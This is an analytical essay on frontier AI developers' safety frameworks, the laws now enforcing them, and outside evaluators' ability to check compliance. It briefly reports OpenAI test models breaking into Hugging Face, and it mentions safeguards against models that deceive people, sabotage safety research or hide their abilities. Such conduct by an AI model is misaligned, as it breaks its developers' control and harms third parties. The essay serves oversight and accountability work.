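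In the essay, Anthropic also makes a new and unusually precise promise not to use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at improving future models during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a small first step, and hopes to formalise such measures over time.

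These events count against the prediction that Anthropic would never hold back a model at its own expense. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost, but a halt announced on 30 November has not yet lasted long enough to decide the matter. The halt also differs from the commitment that Anthropic gave up. Under paragraph IV, a company should publish in advance the process it will follow when a model reaches a threshold, so that outsiders know when it must stop and what would allow it to resume. A voluntary pause can be just as long and useful, but the company can end it at any time without breaking a promise.

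## Whether firms kept to their frameworks, and what the law now requires

For a year and a half after the Seoul summit, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than criticism. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Companies still write the rules themselves, but the state's attorney general can now seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

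Fortune (2026) reports that the duty applies to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, adds that a catastrophic risk means an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and that the act bans misleading statements about compliance. The ban can apply to a company that describes its conduct dishonestly, even if its framework is too loose to violate. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

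*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the act. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The act also turns one promise from the Seoul preamble into a duty. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

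### What the public can read and what officials receive

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

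The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it supports the AI Act, which is binding. The code differs most from the American laws in how much information is made public.

| Rules | What companies publish | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework; a report with each new frontier model; reasons for material changes | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
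| New York, RAISE Act | The framework | Reports of critical safety incidents |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents |

Under the code, the regulator may know much more than the public, which sees a summary. California requires companies to publish the framework itself, though they may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. A company that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The Seoul commitments did not require companies to list what they left out.

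None of this lets the public see whether a company follows its rules internally. SB 53 relies partly on employees to report problems and protects those who do. The Illinois audits could reveal more if the auditors see internal records and enough of their findings become public.

### Do fines reward vague wording?

A company that can be fined only for breaking its own framework has a reason to write one that is hard to break. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project described the act as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. xAI's 2025 framework would be almost impossible to violate because it listed procedures the company "may" use.

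The direct financial incentive for vague wording is small, however. A company that promised to finish testing within 30 days of each trigger and missed two deadlines in 20 rounds would owe at most $2 million, if each miss counted as one violation. A company that promised to test "periodically" would owe nothing. That $2 million is 0.4% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the duty applies, and a far smaller share of the largest developers' revenue. Lawyers probably worry more about a public finding that their client broke the law, which also favours vague wording.

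Regulators can push for more detail. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be as it implements the act. The EU's code already calls for "measurable" risk tiers, although OpenAI's response to it shows that a company can conclude it has met this requirement while giving very few numbers.

Anthropic dealt with the problem by writing two documents. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. In it, Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and praised the law for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause from the voluntary policy. OpenAI has also kept two documents since May 2026.

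A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a company can set ambitious goals in its voluntary policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. The legal document may also cover more risks. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, which its voluntary policy no longer mentions. But the company then doesn't offer its better-known document as its legal commitment. Someone who finds that Anthropic broke its Responsible Scaling Policy would still have to show that it also broke the compliance framework or misled the public.

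### Models released before their safety reports

Before SB 53, critics mostly complained that companies had released models without system cards. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without one (xAI calls them model cards). Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI*, TechCrunch). xAI had not published the results. It published the card on 20 August, about six weeks after the model and on the same day as its finished framework.

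If Hendrycks was right, xAI may have kept its Seoul promise to assess a model before deployment, but for those six weeks it hardly kept its promise to be transparent about the assessment. Critics also had little basis for holding xAI to its own draft framework, which applied only to future models "not currently in development" in February 2025 and so did not cover Grok 4 if work on the model had already begun. xAI had promised to update the draft within three months but took about six.

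Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Zeff reported in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) that Google had described the first release as experimental and planned to publish the card once the model was generally available. Sixty British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

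OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies' defences depended on how they classified their models. OpenAI's is plausible, since it already had stronger models and the Seoul text covers only the frontier. Google's is weaker because anyone could use its model, and labelling it experimental did not make it less dangerous.

SB 53 makes such arguments harder to sustain. A developer must publish its report on a new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model, so a gap like xAI's would now break the law if the company is large enough for the act to apply. The act does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, but it would be hard to fit a preview open to the general public within that exception.

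### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan reports that The Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires at that level. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities.

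OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, it wrote that the extra safeguards are required only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, meaning it can work for long stretches without human help. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

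The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not show that the new model lacked autonomy. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI treated uncertain evidence more cautiously in cybersecurity than in autonomy. According to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity but activated the associated safeguards anyway. Its evidence on autonomy was also indirect, yet it relied on that evidence to leave safeguards out. Although the proxy tests may well have given a clear result, equal caution would have meant adding the autonomy safeguards too, or at least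 explaining why the evidence was good enough.

The watchdog is also right about timing, because a clarification published with the model comes too late for anyone to object before the release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If California read frameworks that way, unclear wording would be a risk for the company that wrote it, whereas accepting the company's reading whenever two are possible would make vague clauses the safest to write. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

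### A break-in that the law did not cover

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. This was much more serious than a disputed clause, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The law probably did not apply because most of its definition of a critical safety incident concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the part about models that deceive their developers excludes evaluations.

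In August OpenAI called for the law to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. One expert told Fortune that a tougher law might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, told Pho that this was a mistake.

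The state could act without SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News reports that the state also alleges deceptive safety claims (*California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

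OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but they limit how far vague wording can protect a company, because a company can create a public nuisance regardless of what it promised in its safety framework. OpenAI's chief scientist had already acknowledged the lack of monitoring, and the state could cite that admission without proving that OpenAI broke its own rules.

California may soon have stricter rules to enforce. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill with "speed limits" meant to slow AI development.

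### A lapse that only the company could find

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed its worst known lapse. In May 2025, the company had begun releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Its policy at the time allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users only if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers.

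The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The article also reports that outside vendors vetted these people, and that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the policy was meant to stop. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody who reviewed misuse saw the traffic.

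Anthropic then ran one of its models over everything the contractors had written, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and people it had asked to attack the model accounted for another 378. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk.

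That is reassuring about the consequences, although the search could find only what the model flagged as dangerous. It does not show that Anthropic kept to its policy. The contractors had neither reliable vetting nor monitoring, so on a plain reading the exemption failed the policy's own test. Anthropic accepted that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. It also corrected its February report, which had not considered the contractor platforms, and now rates the risk from its models at that time as low rather than very low.

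No outsider could have caught this, because the evidence was in traffic that Anthropic itself had not been reviewing. The company says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. Rivals may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

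#### Thresholds and dates that moved

The August report also shows how a company can stay within its framework by changing the text. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. It would have struggled to say that they did not meet the old one. Outsiders can compare the two versions, but they cannot judge whether a model falls short of replacing an expert without access to the test results.

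A moved date is easier to assess. Anthropic keeps a log of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and on 5 May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security projects from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had moved resources to a broader programme of security improvements and had become sceptical about one idea, isolated networks, in the next year or two. The goals were never binding, so the delay did not break a commitment, but the log shows readers that the goal slipped by four and a half months and gives the firm's reasons.

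### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

METR's work on Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the closest outside comparison yet of a company's conduct with its framework. A company meets this threshold if, among other things, AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Most of the evidence is inside Anthropic.

In the first outside review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. It also thought the argument missed the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. In an updated version of the review, METR notes that the report depended heavily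 on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

#### What "less than a factor of 2" left out

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called it "plausible" that the overall speedup exceeded two.

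Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It argued, fairly, that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was accurate if the central estimate was right, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the figure was comfortably below the threshold of two, at 1.3 for example, or almost at it.

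In its review of that section, METR thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The disagreement was therefore mainly about how clearly Anthropic had told the public that the question was close.

#### Eleven weeks inside the company

A small team worked with Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team studied the performance of released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Most of its members concluded that Anthropic was probably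 improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, whose answers software can grade.

The figure is uncertain, as the estimates Brinsa and Lorica report make clear.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
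| Models from other laboratories included | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about as well as its main one. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look larger than it was. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. That is very close to the policy's definition of a doubling.

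Whether the threshold is met also depends on why progress sped up. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the causes simply add up and the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Anthropic's policy uses the pace without AI as one of its two baselines. The new pace is about 1.7 times that baseline (2 ÷ 1.2), but twice the earlier pace.

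By these numbers, the threshold is close but not met, and small changes to them would reverse that result. If AI was already helping a good deal before October 2025, the true baseline without AI is lower and the acceleration is larger. Ajeya Cotra read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Cotra works at METR but was not describing her own investigation.

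Staff impressions cannot settle the matter. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimates also don't measure the overall pace of research, since researchers who set up experiments quickly may still have to wait for a training run.

#### The missing evidence

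Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said the details were commercially sensitive and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

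The safety argument for the redactions deserves some weight, because a precise account of how to speed up AI research could help other companies do so, which is the danger the threshold is meant to catch. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. Readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the investigation, and suggested that Congress should obtain the full report. That would fit the Seoul text's request that companies share with trusted actors what they cannot publish.

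Access also depended on Anthropic's consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, their earlier review of another part of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. By mid-August the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review, according to The Next Web.

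#### The threshold met by expectation

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in the prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner traces how the prospectus changed over two weeks. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and by then it was also warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a line saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

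Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed only the company's safety documents would have missed the most important event in the policy's history so far. The disclosure appeared in a document for investors, and securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about material facts. That legal risk may have encouraged candour at least as much as the policy did.

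The declaration lends some support to Karnofsky's argument that a company can be more honest about risk if admitting it doesn't oblige the company to stop. Anthropic made such an admission nine months after dropping the pause requirement. One case can't show that it would have stayed silent under the old policy, and the admission had much milder consequences for the company under the new one.

Outsiders could check the parts of this episode very unevenly.

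| Claim | What the public had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast | METR's estimates and the scores of released models | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| The August report understated the acceleration | METR's verdict and the figure of 1.97 | The private report |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | METR's guess of about 80% | Some of the evidence for and against other causes |
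| Anthropic had met the threshold | The policy's definition and the declaration | The forecasts behind it |

The scores of released models are weaker evidence than METR had. Mowshowitz points out that those scores alone could fit a single sudden jump in otherwise steady progress, but that adding internal models makes this explanation untenable. Outsiders cannot test internal models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one of them, Model 2, appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model in August, and that the company had no plans to release it.

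The declaration was the hardest part to verify. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR says the redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. Outsiders could confirm that the policy allows a threshold to be met on the basis of an expectation, but they could not tell whether this expectation was reasonable or whether Anthropic should have formed it in July.

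## Which features let outsiders check a disclosure

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's declaration that it had met its AI research threshold, because they lacked the forecasts behind it. Other commitments are so vague that hardly any evidence could show a breach.

The argument for commitments that outsiders can check has four premises:

1. Companies publish frameworks partly so that outsiders can hold them to their word.
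2. Outsiders can do this only if they can tell a kept commitment from a broken one.
3. To tell the difference, they need a measurable condition, a due date, a fixed response, a named decision-maker, published evidence and a record of changes.
4. These six features are worth their cost.

If the premises hold, companies should build the features into their frameworks, starting with the commitments that matter most.

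Suppose a company promises to act responsibly if a model becomes dangerously good at hacking. This promise is so vague that the company can hardly break it. Adding a measurable condition, such as the model completing three of ten named hacking exercises without human help, would let testers agree on whether the condition holds. The company could still put off the tests for a year, so the promise also needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days after training ends. It needs a fixed response too, because the company could otherwise find that the condition holds and change nothing. For example, the company might promise that nobody will use the model outside a sealed test environment until hired attackers have spent 100 hours failing to get past the model's safeguards.

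Outsiders now know what would count as a breach, but they still have to find out whether one has happened. If the chief security officer must sign the decision, outsiders know whom to ask. If the company publishes the score, the dates and the signed decision, they can compare its conduct with its promise. If it also keeps a record of changes, they will notice if it raises the threshold from three exercises to five in the week before the tests. Naming the decision-maker matters least, because outsiders can spot a missed deadline without knowing who missed it.

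### What each kind of outsider can check

How much outsiders can check also depends on their access. The public has only documents and released models. An evaluator can see internal data if the company agrees, and a regulator or a legally mandated auditor can demand it.

| Commitment | The public | An evaluator with internal data | A regulator or auditor with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report, or explain a change, by a set date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
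| Test each model before release | Only whether results appeared in time | Yes, from dated test records | Yes |
| Keep a model below a capability threshold | Only if the test is public and the model is released | Largely, if it can use the model | Yes, with enough expertise |
| Run a filter on all traffic | No | Only on the systems it knows about | Yes, if it can demand a full list of systems |
| Protect the weights from theft | No | Only if the agreement covers security | Yes, by inspection |
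| Halt if safeguards fall short | Only whether the company released the model | Yes, while it has access | Yes, and it may be able to penalise a breach |

Anthropic's filters did not run on its contractor platforms until April 2026, which shows why the list of systems matters. An evaluator who asked how well the filters worked would have seen results only from the traffic they covered. Finding the gap required comparing all routes to the models with the routes that had filters.

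#### The terms of METR's pilot

METR tried out evaluator access with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, its internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The exercise assessed companies over a fixed period rather than a single model before its release, so it could cover models that are never released to the public.

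The companies could not veto the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, but only as notice. But any company could have left silently at any time before approving the use of its non-public information. Each could also remove or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR told readers about this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions on risk.

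METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR needs good relationships with the companies, and this affected its choices. It was slow to contest redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. A lack of criticism in such a report is therefore only weak evidence that a company did well.

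METR had better terms for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, because it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see how much was missing. Readers had less help with Anthropic's February Risk Report, because METR reviewed the report's argument but not whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence behind it.

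Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but an evaluator that cannot work without a company's cooperation still depends on that company.

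Legal powers remove outsiders' dependence on a company's willingness to cooperate, since a company cannot silently withdraw from a subpoena. But they don't supply expertise. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials also need a clear rule to enforce, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework under SB 53 is still legally unclear.

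#### What METR wants companies to share

METR published its views on what companies should share about frontier risks in June 2025. Its current proposal, in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, is for developers to work with it on three questions about AI inside the company:

- What do internal incidents reveal about misalignment, and could training be suppressing evidence of something worse?
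- Could the company's internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- How much is AI automation accelerating the growth of capabilities?

These questions concern how a company uses all its models, including unreleased ones, so a system card for one released model can hardly cover them.

Shared standards could make promises about evidence easier to check. In a progress report, METR (2025) mentions two that its staff contributed to. STREAM, which began with chemical and biological weapons, covers the information companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A reader can check a company's report item by item if the company has promised to follow a published standard, but not if it has promised only to share results "as appropriate".

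### Six clauses put to the test

The table below applies the six features to one clause from each of six companies. Anthropic's clause is from version 3.4 of its policy, and OpenAI's is from the framework it is now rewriting. The other four date from 2025. In the first five columns, "no" means the clause lacks the feature, though the company may supply it elsewhere. The last column covers the whole framework. There, "by law" means SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes, if the company is large enough and the clause belongs to its legal framework.

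| Clause | Measurable condition | Due date | Fixed response | Named decision-maker | Published evidence | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a risk report every three to six months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Microsoft: a capability screening "at least every six months" | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | By law |
| OpenAI: "halt further development" at a Critical threshold without specified safeguards | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
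| xAI: deploy if the model answers fewer than one in twenty "restricted queries" | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | By law |
| Google DeepMind: reassess versions with "meaningful new capabilities" | No | No | Partly | No | No | By law |
| Amazon: "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | By law |

Anthropic's clause is the easiest to check because anyone can count the months between reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether each assessment is adequate, and a changelog accompanies the policy. Redactions keep some of the evidence private. But the clause is easy to check mainly because it requires a document. Anthropic could publish a report on time that admits to a serious risk and still keep this promise. A checkable commitment can therefore be weak, and outsiders have to judge its strength separately.

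Microsoft's clause sets a firm date and requires a deeper assessment of any model that shows frontier capabilities, though that term leaves some room for judgement. The larger problem is that the clause does not require Microsoft to publish the date of each screening, so outsiders would not notice a missed one. Adding a sentence that requires Microsoft to publish these dates would fix this.

OpenAI's description of a Critical model is detailed enough for experts to argue about, and its leadership makes the final decision after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. But the clause sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical. With Astra, more than three weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning and its conclusion. OpenAI announced both, though this clause did not require it to. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified its own safeguards, so the response is only partly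 fixed in advance. OpenAI gave general reasons for its last rewrite, so it rates "partly" for the record of changes.

The xAI clause is the only one of the six with a percentage, but the result depends on which queries xAI tests. Suppose a model answers 80 of 1,000 restricted queries. That is 8%, above the limit of 5%. If xAI then adds 1,000 crude requests that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 4% and the model passes, although it is just as dangerous as before. The condition would be fully measurable only if xAI fixed the set of queries in advance or let an evaluator choose them.

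Google DeepMind decides which capabilities are "meaningful", and its framework leaves decisions to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". The framework does commit the company to a risk assessment if a version qualifies. Amazon's clause at least depends on a threshold Amazon has described, and it names a team, though not the person who judges its work.

More access would help outsiders check some of these clauses but not others. An evaluator with Microsoft's internal records could quickly determine whether the company had missed a screening. But even long access to Amazon might not let an evaluator or a regulator find a breach of the clause in the table, because the clause sets no standard for the safeguards.

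### Frameworks as tools for learning

Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way to hold it to account. Staff write down their best thinking about a new kind of risk, try it out and revise it. Companies would disclose less if outsiders treated every sentence as a promise, because their lawyers would delete the most informative ones.

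The danger is real, but the companies have already accepted accountability as a purpose of their frameworks. Alaga and colleagues point out that it is one of the three outcomes in the Seoul commitments, and SB 53 has since legally required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company can protect its exploratory thinking by labelling it, as Anthropic does with the goals in its Roadmap, and can list its binding rules separately.

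Most of the six features also help a team learn. If a team writes down in advance which test result would worry it, it can later discover that it was wrong. It can't do this if it planned only to respond "appropriately", because any response would fit that plan.

### Audits instead of public detail

The public may also not need to be able to tell whether a firm has kept a commitment, as long as a competent evaluator can. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It prefers to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a good arrangement for matters such as the protection of model weights, where few readers could interpret the details.

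If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can check the evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to recognise a competent evaluator and harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra works at METR, so following this advice would expose Cotra's own employer to scrutiny.

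Cotra sees two other advantages in public evidence. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what each publishes. Outside scientists also have different incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone but they gain far less than company staff from moving fast.

METR's autumn assessment supports Cotra's case. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. If specialists with full access can disagree about what the evidence means, readers who see only the conclusion miss a good deal. Full publication is unrealistic, and Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and must negotiate redactions. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach omitted its prompts and code, yet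 Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as Cotra could.

A sensible approach would be to publish the condition, the date, the decision, the evaluator's findings and a description of whatever is missing, and to give the evaluator the rest. An audit can replace some published evidence, but firms still need to make clear commitments so that auditors have a standard to check them against.

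### Perplexity and the gaming of thresholds

When a threshold is precise, a company knows exactly what it has to stay below and may find a way to do so without becoming any safer. A recent dispute about this problem concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over a passage, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing at random among eight tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

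In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the idea as a commitment by each company not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Such a rule would have a fixed response and a far more measurable condition than most frameworks have.

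Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He said that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies can easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that loss does not measure.

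OpenAI's own figures support the first complaint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

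Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the frontier gained ten points in a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would still gain about five. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, but is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Companies under a cap might also put more effort into the kinds of progress it doesn't restrict.

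Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln(*p*) adds up to 500 over the passage for each. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens has a loss of 2.0 per token and a perplexity of about 7.4, while one that splits it into 200 has a loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of about 12.2. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to agree on the test passages and keep them out of the training data. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured its own models on only a small amount of text kept out of training.

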